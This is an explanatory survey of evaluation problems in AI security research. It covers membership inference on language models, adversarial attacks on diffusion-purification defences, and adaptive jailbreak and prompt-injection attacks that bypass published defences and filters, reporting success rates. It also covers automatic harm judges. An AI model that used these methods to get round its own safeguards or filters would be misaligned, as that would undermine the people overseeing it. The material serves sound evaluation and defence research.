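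When texts are randomly split into members (used in training) and non-members, an attack can exceed 50% accuracy only if the model contains information about its training texts, because nothing else separates the two groups. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) make this point in *CheckMIABench*, then imagine adding "The quick, brown fox jumps" to the start of every member and none of the non-members. An attacker could then identify almost every member by looking for the phrase, without querying the model.

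### Wikipedia before 2017 and after 2023

Outsiders studying a web-trained model rarely have a random set of held-back texts, so they have to collect non-members afterwards. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, 2023) proposed separating members from non-members by date. Its WikiMIA dataset uses 394 Wikipedia articles about events before 2017 as members and 394 articles created after 1 January 2023 as non-members. A model released between those dates had probably trained on Wikipedia, but it could not have trained on articles about events after its release. The dataset therefore worked for many models, and its designers could update it automatically.

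They also proposed an attack, Min-K%, which averages the log-probabilities a model gives to the 20% least likely words in a text. They reasoned that an unseen text is more likely to contain a few words to which the model gives very low probability. Averaged over five models, Min-K% reached an AUC of 0.72 on WikiMIA, compared with 0.67 for the best earlier attack.

But an article about a 2023 event contains names and topics that hardly anyone wrote about before 2023. A model trained in 2022 will assign them low probability, and will assign higher probability to an article from 2016 even if it never trained on that article. Min-K% measures these low probabilities, so its score on WikiMIA depends on an article's age as well as on whether the model trained on it.

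### Classifiers that never consult the model

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested how well membership can be guessed on such datasets without access to the model. Their simplest "blind" method extracts every date mentioned in a text and guesses "member" if the latest is before 2023. At a false positive rate of 5%, it found 52.3% of members in WikiMIA, compared with 43.2% for the best published attack, a refinement of Min-K% that uses the model. A classifier trained on word counts from 80% of the articles found 94.7% of members in the rest.

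They repeated the exercise on seven other datasets. In the table, TPR is the true positive rate at the stated false positive rate.

| Dataset | Source of non-members | Measure | Best published attack | Blind method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Wikipedia events after 2023 | TPR at 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | Books first published in 2023 or later | AUC | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Temporal Wiki | Wikipedia articles from August 2023 on | AUC | 79.6% | 79.9% |
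| Temporal arXiv | Research papers posted just after the training cutoff | AUC | 74.5% | 75.3% |
| arXiv, all against one month | Papers from March 2023, against all earlier ones | TPR at 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, month against month | Papers from March 2023, against February 2023 | TPR at 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI | Image captions translated into English | TPR at 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Gutenberg | Old books added to the Project Gutenberg site later | TPR at 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |

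Some of these wins are too narrow to mean much. The BookMIA result also depends on recognising authors. When no author appeared in both the training and test portions, the blind AUC fell to 80.3%, below that of the published attack. The blind word-count classifiers also learn from labelled examples of members and non-members, which many attacks don't. That would make a comparison between attacks unfair, but it is a fair way to check a dataset, because any method without access to the model should score no better than chance.

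Three of the datasets came from researchers who had tried to remove the shift. For the month-against-month set, they took papers from either side of the training cutoff, and this nearly worked, since the blind method found 2.7% of members where guessing would find 1%. For Gutenberg, they matched the books' original publication years, but the site had changed the format of the preface it adds to each book, for example by ending a web link in ".html" instead of ".htm". Even without the prefaces, the blind method found 16.6% of members. For LAION-MI, they translated foreign captions into English and kept only those that a classifier found hard to tell from members, but some members still contained stray Russian letters or a special space character that the translation software rarely or never produced.

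### What a high score on these datasets means

Das and colleagues conclude that evaluations on these datasets reveal nothing about whether a model leaks its training data. A high score is expected if the model leaks, but also if it leaks nothing and assigns low probability to recent text. The blind classifiers never queried a model, so they provide no evidence that the models are safe. They also don't prove that the published attacks relied only on the shift, since an attack could detect both the shift and leakage.

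*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tests the attacks more directly. It uses Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text with an official test set. With Wikipedia articles from that test set as non-members, Min-K% reached an AUC of 0.517 on the largest model. When articles from August 2023 onwards replaced them, the same attack on the same model reached 0.719. An attack that compares the model's loss with a reference model's rose from 0.579 to 0.796. Duan and colleagues could not reproduce the earlier experiments exactly, so they left open whether the shift explains all of the earlier success.

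They also partly defend the dated datasets, because telling members from later texts is a realistic and useful task. These methods can separate old articles from new ones, although searching for dates would take less work.

### Random splits and stronger attacks

Duan and colleagues tried five attacks on models of up to 12 billion parameters, using the Pile's own split. None exceeded an AUC of 0.6, except on computer code. They attribute the low scores to the enormous training sets, which models usually go through about once, and to the overlap between non-members and the training data. In several domains, over 30% of the seven-word sequences in an average non-member also appeared in the training data. Removing high-overlap non-members raised the AUC for biomedical papers from 0.512 to 0.792, but they warn that this selects unusual non-members and so creates a new shift.

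Milder cleaning can cause the same problem. Wang and colleagues explain that MIMIR, the benchmark that came out of this work, removes non-members that resemble training texts but can't apply the same rule to members. On some of its splits, other researchers' word-count classifiers reached an AUC of up to 0.86. Wang and colleagues instead split texts by whether the model had already trained on them at a saved checkpoint. Because developers shuffle the data before training, both groups are random samples from the same source. On this split, blind classifiers scored between 0.490 and 0.505, and none of six published attacks did significantly better than chance on Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. With standard errors of about 0.013, the experiment could have missed an AUC of 0.52 but not one of 0.7.

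These attacks used little compute, and stronger ones do better. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 language models on random subsets of web text to run LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack, with 128 reference models per target. For models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters trained once on a typical amount of data, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699, with no steady trend by size. Repetition made a bigger difference. Training a 44-million-parameter model twice on half of the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

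*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad et al., 2026) reports the most informative experiment so far. It uses OLMo 2 1B, a model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, published the training data and their order. Banaei and colleagues paired 7,814 documents with others of similar length and difficulty from the same source, then randomly chose one document from each pair to insert into the last 50 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of the model's training. The institute's own run, identical except for the insertions, showed how the model would have behaved without them.

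The main results cover 4,832 pairs of new documents that the model encountered once. In 85.4% of these pairs, training raised the probability of the inserted document more than that of its partner, so a single exposure does affect the model. Attacks without a reference model barely detected this effect, with AUCs between about 0.52 and 0.57. Even with the institute's run as a reference, which no real attacker would have, the main attack identified only 3.8% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. A refined score raised this to 8.8%. When each source had its own threshold, 52.0% of short posts from the question-and-answer network StackExchange were identified, compared with 5.5% of research papers. Among papers, the rate rose to 41% after four exposures and 79% after eight, though each figure is based on only about 100 pairs.

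Web-trained models leak information about which documents they were trained on, but for most documents that appear only once in the training data, the leak is too faint to support a confident claim about whether that document was included. Researchers have run the strong attacks only on models of about a billion parameters, and nobody knows how well they would work on the far larger commercial models.

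### Copyright claims

Shi and colleagues used Min-K% to look for copyrighted books in GPT-3's training data. They set the threshold by comparing 50 books that ChatGPT was known to have memorised with 50 first published in 2023. They then tested 100 books from Books3, a collection of copyrighted works, and the method flagged more than half of the excerpts in nearly 90% of them. They called this strong evidence that GPT-3 had trained on such books. This may well be true, but the threshold separates old, famous books from new ones, and the listed Books3 titles are all old. To rule out age as the explanation, they would have needed older books that GPT-3 had definitely not trained on.

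*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that better-matched books would not be enough. A court would want to know how often the test flags a work that the developer did not use. That rate depends on how the same model would behave if trained without the work, and outsiders can't train such a model. Error rates on other texts are no substitute. Suppose that half of all models trained without a certain novel would still predict it well by luck, and that this is true of no other unseen text. Testing the other texts would suggest a false positive rate of zero, when for this novel it is 50%. Comparing the work with the author's unpublished drafts also fails, because people quote and discuss a published work, and a model can learn from those discussions without training on the work.

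In the OLMo experiment, training on the inserted papers made other papers from the arXiv repository easier for the model to predict, including ones it had never trained on, and this effect was larger than the effect of membership itself. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 of these unseen papers with StackExchange posts, the test wrongly classified the papers as members in more than 99.9% of trials. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, had already warned that attacks often flag close neighbours of a training record as members, and that a defendant could use these errors to discredit an auditor in court.

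Courts don't always need this kind of evidence. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a US court relied on documents and the company's admissions when it ruled on training with books. Nicholas Carlini, who led early work on extracting training data from models, writes in *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright* (2025) that lawyers cite his papers to argue both for and against infringement, although he wrote them about privacy and security. Litigants now dispute the tests themselves. In August 2026, authors in a California case defended an expert who had used a language model to test whether an AI model memorised their works, as Mealey's reported in *Authors* (2026).

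### Contamination checks and deletion audits

Developers also use membership tests to check whether a model trained on a benchmark's questions, which would inflate its score. A natural approach is to compare the published questions with newer ones, but the two sets again differ in date. *Excess Separability* (2026) warns that a high AUC on such a split is not evidence that a method detects memorisation.

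Shi and colleagues avoided this problem in their own contamination experiment. They inserted some benchmark questions into training data, held back others from the same benchmarks, and obtained an average AUC of 0.86 with Min-K%. But they trained the model on only 27 million words or word fragments, and at a high learning rate, meaning the model was adjusted by a large amount after each batch of data. At a tenth of that rate, the AUC for one benchmark fell from 0.91 to 0.64. The average result doesn't carry over to a model trained on a question once among trillions of words.

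The main danger in auditing data deletion is wrongly concluding that it worked. If a test scores close to chance on a document that the model did train on, it will also do so after a failed deletion. An auditor therefore has to show first that the test could detect the document before the deletion. When Shi and colleagues audited a model that developers had altered to forget the Harry Potter books, they compared scores for the same passages before and after the change, so the passages' dates could not explain the result. The scores barely changed for 188 of about 1,000 passages. They then asked the altered model to continue those 188 passages, and for ten of them it produced text that GPT-4 rated as closely similar to the original, which is better evidence than the scores.

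### Newer datasets, shift detectors and inserted identifiers

Researchers who study closed models reply that they have few alternatives to dated text. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, acknowledge WikiMIA's flaw but still use the benchmark for this reason. They also built a harder version that compares Wikipedia summaries from the end of 2016 with later versions of the same summaries, so that both groups cover the same topics.

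In *FiMMIA*, Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova (2025) released a tool that checks text, image, audio and video datasets for shifts without consulting the target model. On the harder WikiMIA, its blind AUC was 57.7%, compared with 64.0% for the best published attack, so pairing the articles removed much of the shift. On WikiMIA-24, which only moves the cutoff for non-members to 2024, the blind AUC was 99.9%. But a low blind score doesn't prove that a dataset is free of shifts. The tool found almost no shift in the images of LAION-MI, although Das and colleagues had found one in its captions.

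In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) match members and non-members on three characteristics and add a deliberately mismatched version, so that users can see how much an attack gains from the mismatch. The original WikiMIA remains in use. Two papers on detection methods, *Gap-K%* (2026) and *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026), report results on it, though both also use MIMIR. A method could score better on WikiMIA simply because it is better at recognising old articles.

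*LLM Dataset Inference*, by Maini, Jia and colleagues, proposes testing for a whole collection instead of one document, which combines the faint traces left by each document. In the OLMo experiment, 13 matched pairs were enough to detect training on a collection 80% of the time, at a false positive rate of 5%. With an earlier published checkpoint as the reference, which is more realistic, the test needed 87 pairs. Using a larger collection doesn't remove a systematic difference between the two groups, because such a difference doesn't average out.

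Data owners who plan ahead can avoid the problem of finding comparable non-members. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a news publisher add a random nine-digit number to each article before posting it. The publisher later ranks the possible numbers by how well the model predicts them. If the set of possible numbers is $\mathcal X$ and the model did not train on the chosen one, the chance that it ranks among the top $k$ is

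$$\text{FPR}\le\frac{k}{|\mathcal X|},$$

because the choice was random and at most $k$ numbers can hold those places. With a billion possible numbers, a place in the top 1,000 would happen by luck at most once in a million times. The publisher needs no knowledge of the training data and no second model. Watermarks can provide similar evidence, and so can getting the model to reproduce a long passage word for word. But the number would show only that the model trained on some copy of the article, perhaps one that another site had posted, and a single appearance may leave too faint a trace to detect. It also can't help authors whose work developers collected before anyone thought of marking it.

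## Attack suites built for image classifiers, used on randomised defences and language models

Robustness tests check whether an attacker can make a model give a wrong or forbidden output. Researchers developed the standard tests on image classifiers, then used them on two kinds of system that behave differently: classifiers that first clean each image with random noise, and language models.

### A fixed classifier and a small change to the pixels

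The attacker starts with a picture that the classifier labels correctly and looks for an almost identical one that gets a different label. Researchers define "almost identical" by limiting how much the picture may change. Under the most common limit, written $\ell_\infty$, no colour value of any pixel may change by more than a fixed amount, usually 8 on a scale of 0 to 255 for the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that the classifier still labels correctly under attack.

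The attacker also knows the classifier's parameters, and so can compute the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the most popular attack, repeats one step many times:

$$x^{(k+1)}=P\Big(x^{(k)}+\eta\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x L\big(f(x^{(k)}),y\big)\Big).$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $L$ is the loss, $\eta$ is the step size, and $P$ moves the picture back inside the limit if the step went too far.

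The PGD attack needs a classifier that gives the same answer every time and has informative gradients. Some defences spoil the gradients without removing the vulnerability, a problem known as gradient masking. For example, multiplying all of a classifier's class scores by 1,000 changes none of its decisions, but it can make the probability for the right class round to exactly 1 and the gradient to exactly 0. PGD then has no gradient to follow, so the test overstates the classifier's robustness.

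### Four attacks with nothing to tune

Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein presented AutoAttack in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. They designed it to catch wrong robustness figures. They blamed many of these on badly tuned attacks, so they combined four attacks that need no tuning.

Two of the four are versions of PGD that set their own step size. They begin with large steps and pause at fixed checkpoints. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps increased the loss, or if progress has stopped, they halve the step size and return to the best picture so far. One version uses the ordinary loss. The other uses a loss based on the class scores $z$:

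$$\mathrm{DLR}=\frac{m-z_y}{s_1-s_3}.$$

Here $z_y$ is the score of the right class, $m$ is the highest score among the wrong classes, and $s_1$ and $s_3$ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. Multiplying every score by 1,000 multiplies the numerator and denominator equally, so this loss doesn't change and the trick described above fails. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and searches at random, with 5,000 queries per picture.

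Croce and Hein ran their AutoAttack suite on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Measured robust accuracy was lower than the original paper reported in all but two cases, and the gap exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models. Anyone could run the suite with modest compute and compare the result with others', and RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, adopted it.

AutoAttack works well on the classifiers it was mainly used to compare, which were trained on attacked images (adversarial training). Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, report results for six such classifiers, three in each of two sizes, under both AutoAttack and ordinary PGD. Accuracy was 2.6 to 3.9 points lower under AutoAttack for all six, and both attacks ranked the classifiers of each size in the same order.

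### Cleaning the picture with random noise

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, proposed a defence called DiffPure that leaves the classifier unchanged and cleans each picture before classifying it. The cleaning uses a diffusion model, a generator that works by removing noise. DiffPure first adds noise to the picture $x_a$ it receives:

$$x'=\sqrt{\alpha}\,x_a+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,z.$$

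Here $z$ is fresh random noise and $\alpha$ is about 0.9 for CIFAR-10. The diffusion model then removes the noise over many steps, each of which adds a little randomness. The attacker's changes are small, so the noise should hide them but leave the main shapes visible. The attack still works if there is too little noise, and the classifier can no longer recognise the image if there is too much.

When a defence uses random noise, AutoAttack computes a gradient for one draw of the noise, but the defence will use another. AutoAttack's rule for halving the step size also becomes unreliable, because the loss can rise or fall by chance.

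The second difficulty is the length of the computation. To get a gradient through many denoising steps, a computer normally has to store the results of every step, and Lee and Kim could fit only 20 steps into 40 gigabytes of memory. Testers have used several ways around this:

- They can ignore the cleaning when computing the gradient, as if it returned the picture unchanged. This is a simple form of an approximation known as BPDA.
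- The adjoint method recovers the intermediate results by solving a second equation, which saves memory but introduces numerical errors.
- A surrogate process cleans the picture in fewer steps, so that the tester can compute its gradient directly.
- Checkpointing stores a few intermediate results and recomputes the rest, which gives the exact gradient but takes longer.

The usual answer to randomness is to average the gradient over $N$ draws $r_1,\dots,r_N$ of the noise, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT):

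$$\bar g=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\nabla_x L\big(f(x;r_n),y\big).$$

The random error in this average shrinks with the square root of $N$, so using 20 draws instead of one reduces it by a factor of about 4.5 but takes 20 times as much computation. An attack with 200 steps and 20 draws per step has to clean a single picture 4,000 times.

Averaging over random draws has limits even with unlimited compute. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argue that different draws can call for different changes to the image, so the average direction may not work well for any of them. They propose attacking only the vulnerable draws.

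### DiffPure's accuracy under different attacks

Nie and colleagues adapted the standard attack suite, AutoAttack, to test their defence, DiffPure. They used the adjoint method to get gradients through the whole defence, and averaged these over 20 random draws. Because this took so much computation, they tested a random sample of 512 images. DiffPure kept 70.64% robust accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with 65.24% for the best adversarially trained classifier of the same size.

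Lee and Kim repeated the test with the same type of classifier, the same limit on pixel changes and another sample of 512 pictures. Under PGD with averaged gradients, accuracy was 74.38% when they computed the gradients with the adjoint method and 46.84% when they used a surrogate process. With the surrogate and AutoAttack instead of PGD, accuracy was 63.60%. The adjoint method's poorer gradients had therefore caused PGD to miss about 28 points of vulnerability, and even with the surrogate's better gradients, AutoAttack missed about 17 points that PGD found.

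In Lee and Kim's tests, the best adversarially trained classifier of this size scored 63.38% under AutoAttack and 66.01% under PGD. DiffPure scored about the same as that classifier under AutoAttack, but 17 points lower when each defence was judged by whichever of the two attacks was stronger against it.

The error could also have led someone to weaken a system. Nie and colleagues had reported that cleaning pictures before passing them to an adversarially trained classifier made it more robust. Lee and Kim found that one such classifier scored 69.03% on its own and 58.24% with the cleaning step.

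In two other tests, DiffPure did about as well as adversarial training. When the limit applied to the total change across the picture instead of to each pixel, it scored 79.45% under PGD, and the best adversarially trained classifier of the same size scored 78.80% under AutoAttack. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, DiffPure scored 38.71% and adversarial training scored 39.11%.

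Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, traced part of AutoAttack's weakness to its code. The suite has a version for randomised defences, but even this version counted an attacked picture as successful after a single wrong answer. If the classifier gets a picture wrong in one cleaning out of ten, AutoAttack might hit that one failure and keep the picture, even if another of its attacks had found a version that the classifier gets wrong eight times out of ten. On a fresh cleaning, the classifier will probably label the kept picture correctly, so the defence looks robust.

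Liu and colleagues corrected this by checking each candidate 20 times and keeping the one that fooled the classifier most often. Measured robustness fell by about 6 to 11 points for three diffusion defences under the per-pixel limit. The table shows how DiffPure's measured robustness depends on the test.

| Tester | Attack | DiffPure's robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | 70.64% |
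| Lee and Kim | PGD, adjoint gradients | 74.38% |
| Lee and Kim | AutoAttack, surrogate gradients | 63.60% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD, surrogate gradients | 46.84% |
| Liu and colleagues | AutoAttack, version for randomised defences | 62.11% |
| Liu and colleagues | AutoAttack, corrected | 56.25% |
| Liu and colleagues | PGD | 55.96% |

Lee and Kim's PGD figure, from surrogate gradients, differs from Liu and colleagues' by nine points, probably because Lee and Kim ran 200 steps with 20 draws each, while Liu and colleagues ran 20 steps with 10. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, used exact gradients with 200 steps and 20 draws and measured 45.83%. Doubling the steps or the draws did not lower this figure, so this type of attack seems to have reached its limit.

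Croce and Hein described AutoAttack only as a minimal test for new defences, not as the ultimate attack. Lee and Kim, citing the software's documentation, note that AutoAttack may not suit randomised defences. But Croce and Hein included randomised defences in their original evaluation, so Nie and colleagues had some reason to think the suite would work on their own randomised defence.

It is also unclear how much of the failure is due to AutoAttack itself. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found errors in every earlier program for computing exact gradients through diffusion defences. Once they fixed the errors, AutoAttack did much better than in previous tests. Attacks tailored to these defences, including DiffHammer and *DiffAttack* (2023), did worse than standard attacks with correct gradients.

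### One attempt or many

Most of these tests clean the final attacked picture once and record whether the classifier gets it right. This matches how people would normally use the defence, but an attacker may be able to submit the same picture again. If the classifier gets a picture wrong in 10% of cleanings, an attacker who submits it ten times has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

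Robust accuracy fell below 17.19% when Kassis and colleagues used their corrected gradients and counted an attack as successful if any of several cleanings of the input failed. Whether this is the right figure depends on how often an attacker can retry in a given application. A login system can block someone after ten failed attempts, but a spammer can keep sending messages to a filter that doesn't remember them. Kassis and colleagues suggest cleaning several copies of the input and taking a majority vote. This helped against standard attacks, but they defeated it with an attack that makes smoother changes across many pixels.

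Researchers also disagree about how much protection the denoising itself provides. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) fixed DiffPure's noise, so that it treated every picture the same way, and found that robust accuracy fell only from 88% to 67%. It concludes that most of the protection comes from the denoising. When Liu and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the random draws, robust accuracy for a similar defence fell from 47.27% to 16.80%, which suggests that most of the protection comes from the randomness. The second result is more convincing, because the 88% comes from one of AutoAttack's PGD attacks and is far above what stronger attacks later measured. But Liu and colleagues assumed an unusually well-informed attacker, and *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) says that the proper way to treat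 randomness is still debated.

*AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a cleaning defence that restores the relationships between different parts of a picture, and reports the best results so far on several benchmarks. DiffPure's history is a reason to wait for outside testing before relying on such results.

### Searching through words

Defences for language models mostly address jailbreaks by users and prompt injections hidden in the material a model reads. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. They argue that researchers treated both threats like attacks on image classifiers, although the methods that work on pixels work much less well on words.

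An attacker can make a pixel very slightly brighter, and a slight change usually has a slight effect, so the gradient is a reliable guide to the next step. Text consists of discrete tokens, with no intermediate values between them. An attacker can compute a gradient for the numbers that represent a token inside the model, but then has to replace the result with a real token, which may behave quite differently. Changing one word can also change the model's answer completely. GCG, a widely used gradient method for text, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total, to optimise a string of only 20 tokens.

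Text attacks also have no agreed limit on how much the attacker can change the input. An altered picture has to stay close to the original, which defines the region to search, but a jailbreak can use any wording. People can exploit this freedom by inventing a new pretext or approach. Skilled people still regularly beat algorithms at attacking language models, even though simple algorithms do better than people against image classifiers.

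Good automatic attacks are scarce and take a lot of compute, so designers of defences have instead reused a static attack set or run a general-purpose optimiser such as GCG on a small budget, without adjusting it to the defence.

### Twelve defences and 500 attackers

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, a group that includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published tests using four kinds of attack: gradient methods, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and human attackers. All four repeat a cycle of proposing an attack, scoring the result and revising the best attempts. In the evolutionary search, for instance, one language model rewrites earlier attempts and another rates how close each came to succeeding.

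They used HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, for jailbreaks. For most prompt injections they used AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which a model handles messages, bookings and files while an attacker tries to redirect it. The table gives the success rate of the best automated attack they report for each defence.

| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
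| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's task after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective instruction | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of injections | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injections | 96% |
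| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Use a separate classifier to filter text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate classifier to filter text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares the actions | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

The static attacks that come with AgentDojo had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. Nasr and colleagues compare the failure of the trained defences to early work on images, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed to protect against new ones. Generating new attacks against the current model throughout training did help with images.

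More than 500 people took part in an online competition with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. The organisers didn't tell them which defences they faced, or whether they faced any, but together they beat every challenge. On a selection of the same tasks, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the participants as a group succeeded 100% of the time. A challenge counted as beaten if anyone solved it, so these figures don't mean that a typical participant beat the algorithm.

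The gap between static and adaptive results has several causes. The adaptive attacker knows more about the defence and also makes more attempts. In the reinforcement learning attack, each case involved 32 sessions of five attempts, and the best attempt counted. A static attack typically gets one attempt per case, so some of the difference would appear even if the attacker learned nothing from earlier failures. For the filters, the attacker also saw the classifier's confidence score, which a real service might not reveal. The adaptive results still contradict a claim that a defence stops nearly all attacks, but the gap reflects more than the value of adapting.

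Automated attackers can also exploit errors in automatic scoring. In tests of the StruQ defence, the attacking model learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, which showed little about the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all the attacks by hand.

### Retests and new defences in 2026

Two papers from 2026 found a smaller gap of the same kind. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) retested a detector that checks the model's internal activity for signs of a jailbreak.

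The defence's designers had reported a 0% attack success rate in some settings, including for an attack they had modified to evade the defence. Derya and Sunar adapted the attack differently and succeeded 46.2% of the time on average across five configurations. The designers had run a nominally adaptive test, much as Nie and colleagues had for DiffPure, but a better attack existed.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* retested seven of the defences that Nasr and colleagues had attacked. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the most effective static attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, compared with 41.8% for the most effective adaptive attack. On an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. The static attacks covered 420 cases, but the adaptive ones covered only 40 cases chosen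 because they were vulnerable, so the comparison probably exaggerates the gap. The adaptive rates are still well below those of Nasr and colleagues, which shows how much such figures depend on the attacker's skill and budget.

Both papers also propose replacements. Derya and Sunar's new detector held the best attack they could design, with full knowledge of the detector, to 7% success at 13 times the computation. The prompt injection paper introduces RETA, which trains a model to check that each action serves the user's task. A simulated attacker, rewarded for variety as well as success, supplies the training examples. Six adaptive attacks each succeeded less than 10% of the time, averaging 2.92% on one model and 3.75% on the other.

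These are better tests than a static list, but they are not conclusive. With 40 cases, a rate below 10% means at most three successes, so the true rate for similar cases could still be about 18%. The designers of each defence also chose the attacks on it, and neither paper reports a contest with human attackers like the one Nasr and colleagues held.

### Realistic attackers and comparable scores

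One objection to adaptive testing is that real attackers have limited time, computing power and knowledge. Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether a defence works, not how many resources it takes to break. They accept that a defence can legitimately rely on attacks needing a lot of computing power, as encryption does, but breaking good encryption takes more than anyone has. They don't think a defence deserves the same trust if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break it in a day.

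That reply is persuasive when someone claims that a defence is robust, but less so when a developer is making a decision about a particular product. A filter that stops casual attackers still reduces harm, and Nasr and colleagues agree that filters are useful for this. Limiting an attacker's access can also matter a great deal. Lee and Kim designed an improved cleaning defence that scored 55.82% against an attacker with full access, but 89.38% under Square Attack, which only sends queries. A developer who keeps the model's parameters secret might reasonably care more about the second figure, if no better query-based attack exists. The human competition is harder to dismiss as unrealistic, because its participants had little information about the systems they beat.

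Another objection to adaptive attacks is that they differ from one defence to the next, whereas static sets let researchers compare defences. Nasr and colleagues concede that their figures are not necessarily comparable across defences. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack because readers could not judge a new defence when every paper used its own attack. But a common test ranks defences fairly only if it is about equally strong against all of them. AutoAttack met that condition for adversarially trained classifiers but not for DiffPure. Static prompt lists are especially prone to this problem because designers can train a defence on the kinds of attack on the list.

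Static attack sets are still useful for finding failures with little effort. If a known attack gets through, the defence definitely has a flaw, which the developer can fix before running a harder test. For defences that pass, Nasr and colleagues recommend that designers try to break their own work by hand, then release it in a form that others can easily attack.

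## Automatic harm graders used on text unlike the text they were checked on

To calculate any jailbreak success rate, researchers must decide which answers were harmful. Nasr and colleagues checked their successes by hand, but most researchers use an automatic judge. Developers compare a new judge with human labels before releasing it. Other researchers then use it on responses from newer models and attacks, and assume it is still as accurate as it was in the original check.

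### Building and checking a judge

The HarmBench request set comes with its own judge, which Mazeika, Phan and colleagues describe in *HarmBench* (2024). They began by writing criteria. A response counts as harmful if the model clearly tries to do what the request asks, even if the malicious code it writes has errors. Vague answers and text that only discusses the request don't count.

People labelled about 600 responses by these criteria. The developers tuned instructions for GPT-4 until its judgments matched the labels well, then trained a smaller open model, Llama 2 13B, to imitate GPT-4. They repeated the training 15 times, each time adding responses on which the two models disagreed. The final judge agreed with the human labels 93.2% of the time, compared with 88.4% for an earlier GPT-4 judge and 66.9% for Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier. It also did well on hard cases, such as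 responses that begin with a refusal and then comply.

This was a careful check by the standards of the field. The labelled responses came from all the models and attacks in the benchmark. But the developers tuned the GPT-4 instructions on the same responses they used to measure agreement, so the 93.2% figure is probably a little high even for similar text.

An agreement score also doesn't show whether a judge's errors are mostly false alarms or missed harm. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) ran the HarmBench judge on 596 of the labelled responses and measured its precision, the share of its flags that were right, and its recall, the share of harmful responses it caught. Precision was 83.5% and recall was 97.4%, so the judge missed few harmful responses, but about one in six of its flags was a false alarm.

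### Newer attacks, other models and harder subjects

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger et al., 2026) describes three ways the text a judge grades can differ from the text its developers checked it on. An attack can distort the model's output, for example by adding a string of gibberish to the request (attack shift). Other models may write in a different style (model shift). And some subjects, such as subtle propaganda, are harder to judge than others, such as explicit violence (data shift).

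To measure the effects, they took 100 HarmBench requests and attacked four open models: Gemma 3 in a 1-billion- and a 27-billion-parameter version, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 32B. They used five attacks:

- Direct prompting sends the plain request, possibly many times.
- GCG optimises a suffix that makes the model more likely to begin with an agreeable answer.
- GCG-REINFORCE does the same, but also uses a judge's scores to guide the search.
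- PAIR has a second model rewrite the request after each failure.
- Best-of-N makes random changes to the request's characters and samples many responses.

People rated 6,642 of the responses from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and responses rated 3 or higher counted as harmful. Schwinn and colleagues compared these ratings with the labels from four automatic judges: HarmBench's, Aegis-Guard, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3.

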